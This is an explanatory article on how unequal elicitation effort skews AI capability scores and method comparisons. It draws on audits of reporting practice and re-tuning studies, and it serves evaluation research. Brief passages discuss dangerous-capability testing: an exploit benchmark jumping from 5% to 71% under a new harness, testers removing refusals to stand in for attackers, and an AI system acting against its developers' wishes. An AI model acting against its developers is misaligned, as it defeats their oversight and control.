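# How uneven elicitation effort distorts estimates of what AI can do, and how to correct for it

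## What a capability score measures and what counts as effort

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Companies and researchers run these tests to compare models and track progress, while safety teams and governments run them to learn whether a model could help someone break into a network or make a weapon. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) compares benchmarks to standardised tests. Their results can have large consequences. The article links a poor result on a speech benchmark in 1987 to the long shortage of AI funding that followed, and a strong result on an image benchmark in 2012 to the boom that ended the shortage.

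A capability score depends on both the model and how hard someone worked to get a good performance out of it. This work is called elicitation. The amount varies greatly between models, tasks and years, and published results typically leave it out. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, a claim about ability that omits the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. The audit also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, that on some tasks where a model acts over many steps, changing the elicitation moved results much more than changing the model version.

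Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define a language model narrowly as its architecture and learned parameters, which together turn a list of text units (tokens) into a score for every possible next token. They treat everything else as a background condition of the test, including the rule that picks a token from those scores, the hidden instructions that a company inserts before the user's first message, and any tools. Under this definition, a model alone cannot answer a question in English, because other software must turn the question into tokens and the scores into an answer. The software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and runs its steps is called the harness, though many sources call it a "scaffold".

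### The kinds of effort

Elicitation effort covers everything that testers or developers spend on drawing out performance:

- Settings search: trying several values for the numerical settings of a method and keeping the best. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, trained each model at three learning rates (the size of each training step) and kept the version that did best on held-back questions.
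- Prompts: rewording the instructions or reordering the worked examples, which, as *LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes, can be enough to reshuffle a ranking.
- Harness: giving the model a command line, so that it can run a program instead of guessing the output.
- Token budget: allowing a million tokens of work on a task where an earlier test allowed fifty thousand.
- Attempts: letting the model try ten times and counting the best try.
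- Feedback on answers: showing the model which checks its program failed and asking for a revision.
- Further training: fine-tuning the model on problems that resemble the test before it takes the test.

Developers make some of this effort before release, where outsiders can't see it. They may add test-style questions to the training data, or choose the data mixture by checking which ones raise benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it cheating, unlike training on the test's own questions, but it means that two models can take the same test with very different amounts of preparation.

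### Splitting a gap in two

Write S(model, task, effort) for the score that a model gets on a task at a given effort. Suppose a published comparison reports model A at effort eA and model B at effort eB, on the same task. The gap splits exactly:

S(A, eA) − S(B, eB) = [S(A, eA) − S(B, eA)] + [S(B, eA) − S(B, eB)]

The first bracket is the gap between the models when both get the effort A got. The second is what B would have gained from getting that effort instead of its own. The term S(B, eA) cancels out of the sum, so people can publish a leaderboard without measuring it, but they need to measure it to interpret the leaderboard.

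In a hypothetical example of what can go wrong, a lab tests its new model A in a custom harness with ten attempts per task, and A scores 62%. The lab gives the rival model B one plain prompt, and B scores 55%.

| | One plain prompt | Custom harness, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 62% (published) |
| Model B | 55% (published) | 70% |

A scores 62 and B scores 55, but B scores 70 when it gets the same level of effort as A. A's apparent 7-point lead is therefore (62 − 70) + (70 − 55) = −8 + 15, where −8 is the difference between A and B at equal effort and 15 is the number of points B lost because it got less help.

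We can also match effort at the lower level by giving both models the plain prompt. B leads again, this time by 5 points. The gap at low effort can differ from the gap at high effort, and can even favor the other model. If A had scored 58% on the plain prompt, A would have been the better model for someone who types a question and B for someone who builds a harness, with no further fact about which was really better.

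Often nobody knows how much effort went into either model's original score, so the comparison has to move both models to some third level of effort. The observed gap between A and B then equals the gap at that level plus however much more B gained from the move than A did. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made this kind of comparison with 56 models. They could not find out how much exam preparation each developer had built in, so they gave every model a large amount of the same extra training. This was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K, a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning. Before the extra training, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones that had used the same computing power by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Afterwards they led by half a point on each,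 too little to distinguish from zero, so nearly all of the original lead came from differences in preparation.

The explanation is convincing because they also ran the experiment in the other direction. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, which gave the copies an artificial lead over the originals of about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. A further round of tuning for both groups closed that lead too.

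### Four inferences that unequal effort can spoil

The simplest error that uneven elicitation effort causes is a wrong estimate of the level of a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. With a new harness called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The first figure understated the model's ability by a factor of about fourteen, even on a single attempt.

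Uneven preparation also distorts rankings. Zhang and colleagues ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's own training questions. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, this means two benchmarks put about three quarters of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning, and nearly nine in ten after. Developers have little reason to prepare their models equally on their own. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that current benchmarks create a game between developers with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies they choose, at least one developer could gain by changing its own. If every model gets the same tuning before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly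 one equilibrium, and it ranks models by underlying quality.

Estimates of the speed of progress have the same error, because newer models tend to be better prepared. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score available at each amount of training compute, once for models from before November 2023 and once for all models. The area between the two lines, a measure of progress, shrank to about a sixth of its original size when the models were equally prepared.

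The fourth inference is about which kinds of task AI is good at, and here the error is easiest to miss. The newer models in that study led on MMLU but not on ARC Challenge (science questions) or HellaSwag (common sense). They had become better at multiple-choice exams, which could easily be mistaken for a gain in knowledge without a gain in common sense. MMLU lists four options and asks the model to pick one, whereas the other two tests are usually scored by which completion the model rates as most probable. When the researchers rewrote ARC and HellaSwag in the MMLU format, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. When they scored MMLU the other way, the newer models' lead shrank to under a point.

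Some gaps between models are real and remain after effort is matched, and we have to measure to find out which. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared a base model for mathematics with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning, whose published scores were 27 points higher on average. They then trained every model briefly on the benchmark itself. Each model was given the correct answer to one problem and, for the rest, was rewarded for matching its own most common answer. The average lead almost vanished, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's output, stayed ahead. All these studies used open models of at most 70 billion parameters, mostly on short questions, so the sizes of their corrections are a poor guide to the long-running agents of 2026.

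### Why a success counts for more than a failure

Let R be the set of efforts that a tester is prepared to count as fair. What a model can do on a task is the best score it reaches anywhere in R:

C(model, task) = the maximum of S(model, task, e) over all e in R

The capability frontier is then the highest C that any existing system reaches on the task. A tester tries a few efforts out of R, often only one. Apart from luck in the scoring, C is at least as high as the best score obtained, but the test sets no upper limit on it. Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds, because no principled method exists for telling whether a tester has found the best elicitation.

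A success is not valid if the model memorised the solution or a bug in the scoring code accepted a wrong answer. METR's (2024) guidelines for testers list signs of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotation of an existing solution, or a high score from a run that shows poor understanding. METR asks for specific evidence before anyone discards a success, because a developer that wanted a low score could otherwise dismiss its model's successes as spurious. Even a valid success supports only a narrow conclusion. A model that answers 60% of a set of security questions correctly will probably get about 60% on further questions from the same set, but work in a real network involves different tasks, so the score may not carry over. Harding and Sharadin also require a model to do something reliably before it counts as a capability, and one success in a thousand tries shows only that success is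 possible.

Evaluators need to sort failures by cause before drawing conclusions from them. METR separates spurious failures, where the harness cut off the instructions or the model refused on ethical grounds, from "real" ones, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, which have no obvious fix. Some failures fall in between because fixing them involves a trade-off. For example, a model that runs out of tokens because it checks every step would do better on that task with less caution, but perhaps worse on others. METR calls the scheme informed guesswork that it has not tested experimentally. Even a "real" failure may be caused by the harness, and METR concedes that another team trying a hundred strategies might find a large gain within a week.

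A failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a capable model would very probably have passed the test as run, a failure should lower the estimated probability that the model has the capability, by an amount that a probability formula can give. A failure after one careless prompt should hardly change that estimate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open problem how to prove that a capability is absent without trying every possible input.

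### The objection from unlimited help

A sceptic could object that if no failure is final because a better harness might exist, then any model can do anything with a good enough harness. A model can copy out an answer that is already in its prompt, and a weak text predictor can play chess like a grandmaster if its harness includes a chess engine and it passes the moves along. With no limit on R, C is 100% for practically every model on every task, so the word "capability" no longer distinguishes between models or tasks.

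The sceptic is right about unlimited R, so anyone who makes a capability claim has to state how much help they assume. That amount is the reference effort. METR aims to measure what a model could do with "plausible" amounts of improvement after training, which is vague, but its guidelines also include a usable rule about where the help may come from. Engineers improve the system on one set of tasks and measure it on another. They may add facts to the prompt that help on all tasks, such as today's date or how the tools work, but not a hint that helps on only one. If the model fails because it lacked such a hint, the failure counts as real. This rule stops engineers from building solutions into the harness, and they can apply it without a theory of what the model "knows".

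*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* raises the problem of capabilities that a model shows only because the elicitation was so heavily optimised. Fine-tuning is hard to classify because it can bring out a skill the model already has or teach it a new one. The single solved problem in Wang and Heckel's method can't have taught a model much mathematics, but the 600,000 problems that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used may well have. This matters less for comparing models, because every model got the same training, but it matters a good deal for stating what a model could do before that training.

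The right reference effort depends on whose abilities are in question. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can write malware from the claim that an inexperienced programmer can write malware using the model. The second claim can be true when the first is false, and it already specifies the user's skill level.

| Who will use the model | Reasonable reference effort | How to treat the results |
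|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The product as sold, a plain prompt, one or two tries | A refusal is a failure |
| Developer | Fine-tuning on the developer's own data, a purpose-built harness | Rank models after equal tuning |
| Well-funded attacker | Custom harness, expert help, many attempts, fine-tuning where the attacker has the weights | A refusal is an obstacle for testers to remove |

LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that fine-tunes every model before testing it, compares choosing between models to choosing between a weaker student who crammed and a stronger one who came unprepared. A developer who plans to fine-tune the model anyway should prefer the stronger student. An ordinary user gets the model as it is, so the weaker student who crammed may be the better choice.

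The choice is harder for attackers because they differ so much. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes attackers' skill at elicitation from their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires elicitation to match both the capabilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not the specialists of a hostile state. Any advantage testers have comes partly from privileged access, for instance to versions of the model without safety training, and they lose most of it if the model's weights are public or stolen. For an AI system that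 acts on its own against its developers' wishes, the relevant effort would be whatever the system could apply to eliciting its own abilities, and a human team's best attempt is not a safe substitute for that.

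## Finding out how much effort lies behind a published result

A reader has to find out what the testers did before judging whether they put in enough effort. The details are scattered across the methods section, the appendix and the code, and some are usually missing. The reader can start by filling in a list of nine facts, marking each one as stated, inferred or unknown.

| Fact | What to record | If the paper omits it |
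|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The provider's exact identifier, since "ChatGPT" covers many models | List every version on offer at the time |
| Date of testing | First and last day | It lies between the model's release and the paper's submission |
| Reasoning setting | On or off, and how much thinking the testers allowed | Look up the provider's default for that period |
| Tools | Web search, running code, databases | Check whether the testers used the chat product or the programming interface |
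| Harness | Name, version, and whether it kept memory between questions | Look in the code |
| Token budget | The cap per attempt, and the tokens used | Look for answers that break off |
| Attempts | Runs per question, and whether the score is the average or the best | Look for repeated runs in the raw data |
| Feedback | Whether the model learned that an answer was wrong and could try again | Read the transcripts |
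| Tuning | Who adjusted the prompts and settings, on which questions, for how long | Ask the testers |

Some published checklists include many of the same items. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, advises readers to request token counts, sample counts and relevant tool calls. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) sets out standards for researchers who use these models as instruments. The minimum items in its *GUIDE-LLM checklist* include the model version, the date of access, the exact prompts, and whether the model retained information between exchanges.

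The date of a test matters even when the model version appears fixed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests whether models can apply rules with exceptions, such as those for who qualifies for a benefit. Several of its scores did not replicate six weeks later with the same prompt and harness. One earlier figure came from a reduced reasoning setting, and no script saved with the project could reproduce it. Without a dated record of the settings, a reader can't tell whether the model or the test changed.

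### How much papers leave out

In their audit *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor measured how common these omissions are. They searched OpenAlex, a public index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT" in the title. They kept 18,574 of the 112,303 candidates, each of which tested at least one named language model on an applied task and reported a number. They used a language model to read the papers and checked its results against their own coding of a sample.

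Gringras and Salahshoor measured each paper's distance from the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A paper's gap is the score of the best model publicly available on the test date, minus the score of the best model that the paper tested. Across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it, the median gap was 10.45 points. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About one paper in six tested the best model available.

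The gap grew by 4.07 points a year, while the frontier rose by about 12.5. Researchers were therefore moving to newer models at roughly two thirds of the speed needed to keep up.

The median gap is almost bound to be positive, because a tested model can hardly be ahead of the best one available, but its size is much less certain. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available gave a test date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers may be unrepresentative, since researchers who report dates may also choose newer models. But the assumed delay may instead be too short, in which case the audit compared many models with ones that did not yet exist at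 the time of testing. When the assumed delay was a year, the overall median fell to 3.83 points, close to the figure for the dated papers. With no delay, it rose to 14.84.

Vague model names add to the uncertainty. In 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026, the best model tested was apparently GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of them named such a model. Most of the others said "ChatGPT" without a version, which the audit counted as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of those researchers may have used a much better model without recording it.

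Papers often left out the settings as well. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether reasoning was on. Where the model could use tools, 5.6% of full texts covered tool use. Disclosure of prompting was more common, at 71.9%. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (about 1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model, although the share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

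*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found a similar drift in medicine with a different measure. For each study, it measured the time between the release of the newest model named and the study's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters at the start of 2023 to 6.08 in mid-2026. Unlike the index gap, this figure includes the wait for publication, so it is closer to the gap a reader of a new paper faces.

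Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies in that collection, tested the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, against 3 months for preprints, and only half of the trials that named a model specified its version. The trials had a longer lag because 62% of them tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that trials of families still in development lagged no more than other studies did, which suggests that slow research was not the cause. However, only 22 trials tested a current family, so some effect of slow research could have gone unnoticed.

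### From one configuration to "AI"

*Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts it examined stated their conclusions about AI or language models in general. "LLMs fail at diagnosis" counted as general, while "the evaluated system failed" did not. The odds of an abstract generalizing this way rose by about 23% with each year of publication. The coding did not separate general claims based on one weak model from those based on a broad panel of strong models, so the 52.5% may include both.

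Writing "AI" when only one model was tested does more harm to negative findings than to positive ones. One system that does a task is enough to show that AI can do it, but one score from a weak configuration can't show that AI is unable to, because that claim covers the whole capability frontier. *REFORMS*, a reporting checklist for science that relies on machine learning (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), asks researchers to name the population their claim is about and to justify their data as representative of it. If we ask the same of models, a paper that tested one cheap model has a sample of one, which probably doesn't represent the population its claim is about.

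Gringras and Salahshoor also counted papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, used minimal settings or left key ones unreported, and made a general claim about AI without any human comparison. In the fields where they expected such a comparison, 8.9% of papers met all three conditions. The share was 36.8% when either a general claim or a missing comparison was enough to meet the third.

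Their remedy is a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which covers the identity of the model, the reason for choosing that tier, the reasoning, tool, harness and prompt settings, the number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence. They propose that journals reject any paper that doesn't state the exact model version, the reasoning setting where one exists, and whether its claim is about the frontier, commonly deployed models, or one tier. Reporting these three items would take about two sentences.

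The 13 items would also leave most of the effort unknown. None of their titles mentions feedback during the test or time spent on tuning, so a paper could comply in full without revealing whether someone worked on the prompt for an hour or a month. The items also omit the test date, even though the audit's own median ranges from 3.83 to 14.84 depending on the date assumed. A companion specification does make a missing date grounds for rejection, so the two rules still conflict.

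### Older model, cheaper model, unknown settings

A paper can fall short of the frontier because its model is old, because its model is a cheap version of a better one, or because of how the testers ran it. When the tested model had a stronger sibling, released by the same company at about the same time, the index gap splits into two parts:

gap = (best available model − stronger sibling) + (stronger sibling − tested model)

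The first bracket is the lag due to age, and the second is the lag due to tier. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers with a stronger sibling released within 90 days of the tested model, and a median tier lag of 12.63 points. This median is sensitive to the 90-day cutoff. In 2,588 of those papers the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the audit are exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54. The lag is also positive by construction, because the calculation includes only papers for which a better sibling existed. On a different index, Artificial Analysis's, the median was zero.

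Epoch's index takes each model's best score on a benchmark across the settings tried, so a paper that tests the best available model has an index gap of zero even if it runs the model with reasoning off and no tools. A small gap is therefore not evidence of good elicitation, and readers need to note the settings separately.

The three problems also need different fixes. Researchers can fix a tier problem by paying for the larger model, and an age problem by running a new test on a current model. They may be unable to fix missing settings if the testers kept no record and the provider has withdrawn the version.

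### Why the losses cannot be multiplied

*Frontier Lag* illustrates how such losses could compound. It starts with the 80.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and applies nine downgrades in turn. The final score is 9.9%, or about 0.12 of the original. Dividing a weak result by 0.12 can't work in general as a way to estimate what a frontier system would score, because every score above about 12% would become more than 100%.

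The steps themselves also measure something other than their labels. These are the four largest losses that rest on scores from the benchmark itself:

| Label of the step | Score | Share retained | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 80.8% → 72.5% | 0.90 | Opus 4.6 became the older Opus 4 |
| Lower tier | 72.5% → 63.7% | 0.88 | Opus 4 became Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the previous generation |
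| Weaker harness | 63.7% → 33.6% | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet became Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fewer tools | 33.6% → 23.2% | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet became GPT-4o, in the same harness |

Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the four shares multiply to 23.2/80.8, or 0.29. This ratio only compares GPT-4o in one harness with Opus 4.6 in another, so it can't be used to work out how much of the loss came from reasoning, harness or tools. The tools step did not remove any tools. The remaining five steps are estimates from other evidence. The prompting estimate, for instance, uses results from tests of mathematics and reasoning.

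Even if each factor were measured cleanly, multiplying them would not be justified, because the factors interact. Suppose a system scores 80% with reasoning and tools, 48% without tools, and 48% without reasoning. Removing either one leaves 0.6 of the score, so multiplication predicts 0.6 × 0.6 × 80% = 28.8% without both. But if reasoning and tools help with the same problems, the system may still score 48% without both. Dividing that 48% by 0.36 to estimate the score with both would give 133% instead of the true 80%.

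Interactions can even reverse a technique's effect. *Frontier Lag* cites work by Nori and colleagues (2024) on Medprompt, a set of prompting techniques that raised GPT-4's scores on medical benchmarks but lowered those of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. A correction factor measured on GPT-4 would have adjusted o1-preview's scores in the wrong direction. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that assuming independence is a simplification and that the example is for illustration.

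### Old models and true findings

Gringras and Salahshoor accept that a finding isn't necessarily false because the model tested was behind the frontier. They did not rerun any tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model or better settings. They also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but found no such difference.

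Some weaknesses persist in newer models. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested nine model configurations on legal cases governed by either the current or an earlier version of a statute. All nine got more than 70% of the current-law cases right and less than 25% of the old-law ones. Every configuration tested from two newer families, GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5, still did worse on the old law. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that models from different providers disagree when they score the same company calls. When the researchers rescored 250 of the calls with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google, the scores were closer but still differed.

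These reruns changed the model but kept the same instructions. They are good evidence that the findings were not just products of old models, but weak evidence about what more elicitation would do. For example, they don't show whether giving the legal model a dated library of statutes would close the gap.

### An invented paper, fact by fact

Suppose a paper published in March 2026 concludes that "AI cannot reliably detect dangerous drug interactions". The researchers gave a model 200 prescriptions, each with one dangerous combination. The model found 108 of them (54%), while pharmacists found 85%. The methods section names the model as "M-small" and mentions "a standard prompt". A reader writes to the researchers and fills in the list.

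| Fact | In the paper | From the researchers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | "M-small" | M-small, February 2025 version |
| Date of testing | Missing | June 2025 |
| Reasoning setting | Missing | Off |
| Tools | Missing | None |
| Harness | Missing | A short script, no memory between questions |
| Token budget | Missing | 500 tokens per answer; 14 answers broke off |
| Attempts | Missing | One |
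| Feedback | Missing | None |
| Tuning | "A standard prompt" | One researcher, two afternoons, on other prescriptions |

The reader can immediately correct for the 14 unfinished answers, which the researchers marked wrong even though the token limit caused the failures. If the model had got all 14 right, it would have scored 122 out of 200, or 61%. Its score under these settings is therefore between 54% and 61%, before accounting for a sampling error of about 7 points either way.

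Suppose M-small has an index of 128, the larger M-large has 137, and the best model available in June 2025 had 145. M-small is then 17 points behind the best model, with 8 points due to age and 9 to tier. Without the reply, the 180-day rule would have put the test in September 2025. If the best model by then had 150, the gap would have appeared to be 22 points. If the frontier kept rising by 12.5 points a year, M-small would be about 36 points behind by the time someone read the result in December 2026. None of these numbers can be converted into a score on prescriptions, because the index measures general ability and doesn't measure how much a drug database would help.

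The evidence does not support the claim in the abstract, because the researchers tested neither M-large nor any frontier model, and they ran the model they did test without reasoning or tools. Even the narrower claim that AI could not do this in June 2025 goes beyond the evidence. The results do show that M-small, with a plain prompt and no tools, missed at least a third of the dangerous combinations in this set. That is enough reason for a pharmacy not to rely on M-small used in this way, whatever frontier models can do.

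The researchers could run the same 200 prescriptions through M-small and the best current model, once with the original settings and once with reasoning, a drug database and a higher token limit. The four scores would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the settings and show whether the two interact. If the best model scored 95% with the full settings, the abstract would be wrong about AI in general. If it scored 60%, the abstract's claim would have its first real support, though a determined team might still do better.

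## Comparing methods at equal effort: what happened when old baselines were re-tuned

Papers that introduce a new method usually report how far it beats an older one, the baseline, but the two methods seldom get the same amount of work. Researchers run the new method repeatedly while developing it, and they change settings such as the learning rate or network size whenever a result disappoints them. They may spend weeks on this, then run the baseline with the defaults that came with its code or copy its score from an earlier paper. This can happen without any dishonesty. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, call heavier tuning of the new method "nearly unavoidable" during development.

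Like the gap between models A and B in the earlier example, the published gap is due partly to the method and partly to the extra effort. Readers tend to take all of it as progress. Finding out how much the method contributed requires tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method and running it again. Several groups have done this since 2017.

### Language models, image generators and image recognition

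Melis and colleagues re-tuned the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time. They compared it with the recurrent highway network, from 2016, and a design picked by an automated search from thousands of candidates. They tuned all three with the same automatic tuner, which adjusted six or seven settings and ran about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

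Before the study, the best published scores on a standard text collection, for networks of about 25 million parameters, were 69.0 for an LSTM, 65.4 for the highway network and 64.0 for the automated design (lower is better). After tuning, the LSTM reached 58.3, the automated design 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. The LSTM, the oldest method, improved by about 11 points and went from last to first. The highway network improved by only about 3, probably because its inventors had already tuned it well. Another group, working in parallel, got an LSTM to 57.3.

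Melis and colleagues also checked whether the tuned results came from lucky runs. They retrained the winning versions from different random starting points and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was large enough to trust. The LSTM's lead of 1.4 over the automated design is slightly above that threshold. On a third dataset, where they had the resources for only about a tenth of the usual training, the LSTM tied with the highway network.

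A generative adversarial network (GAN) is an image generator made of two networks, one that produces images and another that tries to tell them from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) gave seven variants the same basic architecture and tried 100 random settings for each on four image collections. They found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the non-saturating GAN, one of the original versions.

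The methods differed more than that conclusion suggests. The measure was a distance between generated and real images, so lower is again better. On photographs of celebrities, a variant called WGAN GP scored 30.0 and the non-saturating GAN scored 55.0. On handwritten digits the order reversed, and WGAN GP scored 20.3 to the non-saturating GAN's 6.8. A related variant, WGAN, had a better average than the non-saturating GAN on each of the four collections, although the margin on digits was only 0.1. Tuning therefore removed most of the supposed ranking, but some methods still worked better on some data.

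The largest gap between claims and re-runs comes from metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that a search with one photograph finds others of the same thing. The methods differ mainly in their loss, the formula that measures how wrong the network's placements are. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* that many papers reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. They re-ran 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 with the same network and tuned the settings of each with 50 rounds of automatic search. On photographs of birds, the nearest image showed the right species 68.1% of the time with the contrastive loss, the highest of the 14. The best newer method beat the contrastive loss by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 on retail products.

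Musgrave and colleagues also examined why the old scores had been so low. Some of them seem to come from a single 2016 paper, whose code used a small part of the image pairs in each batch. The code also set the margin of another old loss to 1, when about 0.1 works best. Later papers cited these numbers instead of running the old losses themselves. Newer methods had other advantages. One widely cited 2017 paper used a network that scored 48.7% on the bird photographs before any metric learning, while its competitors used one that scored 41.1%. Most papers had no separate validation data, so they picked their best version by its test score. In *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*, Fehervari, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019) report that they could not match published results without tricks that the original papers had left out.

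Musgrave and colleagues cite similar critiques of other fields, including "Are we really making much progress?" (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019), which is about neural recommender systems.

The clearest evidence that the effort was lopsided comes from Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021), in *Tune It or Don't Use It*. They studied image classification with little training data, often 50 images per class, and compared eight specialised methods with an ordinary classifier. Each got 100 or 250 tuning trials per dataset. The ordinary classifier averaged 67.9% over six datasets and beat seven of the eight. Only Harmonic Networks did better, with 68.7%. In three cases they could also compare their scores with those in the original papers:

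| Method that the paper proposed | Paper's baseline | Re-tuned baseline | Change in the proposed method's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks | 46.5% | 58.2% | about −0.5 points |
| Harmonic Networks | 52.2% | 58.2% | about −2 points |
| Full Convolution | 26.4% | 45.0% | about +5 points |

The baselines rose by roughly 12, 6 and 18 points, while the proposed methods changed much less, as we would expect if their inventors had already tuned them. The comparison isn't exact, because each paper drew its own random sample of training images. But Brigato and colleagues also ran the ordinary classifier with typical default settings on their own sample, and it scored about 46%, compared with 58% after tuning. Tuning just the learning rate and the weight decay (which pulls parameters towards zero) therefore added about 12 points on identical data.

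Re-tuning studies can also be unfair to the new methods. Brigato and colleagues chose the length of training and the number of trials from preliminary experiments with the baseline. They also ran one competing method without its loss functions because they could not work them out from its paper. Musgrave and colleagues fixed the batch size at 32 images for every method, but when they raised the batch size to 256, one of the weakest methods in their tables performed as well as the rest. A group that re-runs ten methods is unlikely to know any of them as well as the inventors do, so a finding that a new method adds nothing also needs checking.

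### Optimizers for language models

The same problem recently turned up in pretraining, the most expensive part of building a language model. An optimizer is the rule that changes a model's parameters after each batch of training data. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for years, but a series of papers claimed that other optimizers could reach the same result 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that many of these papers took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.

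If both speedups refer to the same model and the same amount of data, they multiply:

claimed speedup = speedup from tuning the baseline × speedup from the new optimizer

A claimed 2× over a baseline that tuning would make 2× faster leaves a factor of 1, or no gain at all.

Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly reduced the model's error, and repeated this until no change helped. To calculate a speedup, they fitted a curve of AdamW's error against the amount of training data. If a rival reached a given error with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion according to the curve, the speedup was 1.3×.

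No rival was more than 1.4× as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best optimizers were only about 1.1× as fast, and the improvement no longer carried over to benchmarks. AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten of them, and Muon, a leading rival, averaged 67.0%. A fitted trend suggests that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but that extrapolation is unreliable because the largest model in the study was about a sixth of that size.

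The paper that introduced the Soap optimizer supports this explanation. It searched the baseline's settings independently and claimed only 1.4×, the closest of the published claims to what Wen and colleagues measured.

The study also shows why giving both methods identical settings isn't enough. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them. Even tuning can give misleading results if another part of the experiment is flawed. The original experiments on Sophia, another optimizer, included a search for AdamW's best learning rate, but the software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made that rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters.

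Careful tuning doesn't guarantee agreement either. Semenov and colleagues and Wen and colleagues benchmarked optimizers at about the same time. Semenov's group ranked two variants of AdamW above Muon, and Wen's found the opposite, probably because they used different batch sizes to suit different hardware. Semenov's group did its most thorough tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000. If that explains the disagreement, each ranking may be right for the hardware it was meant to suit.

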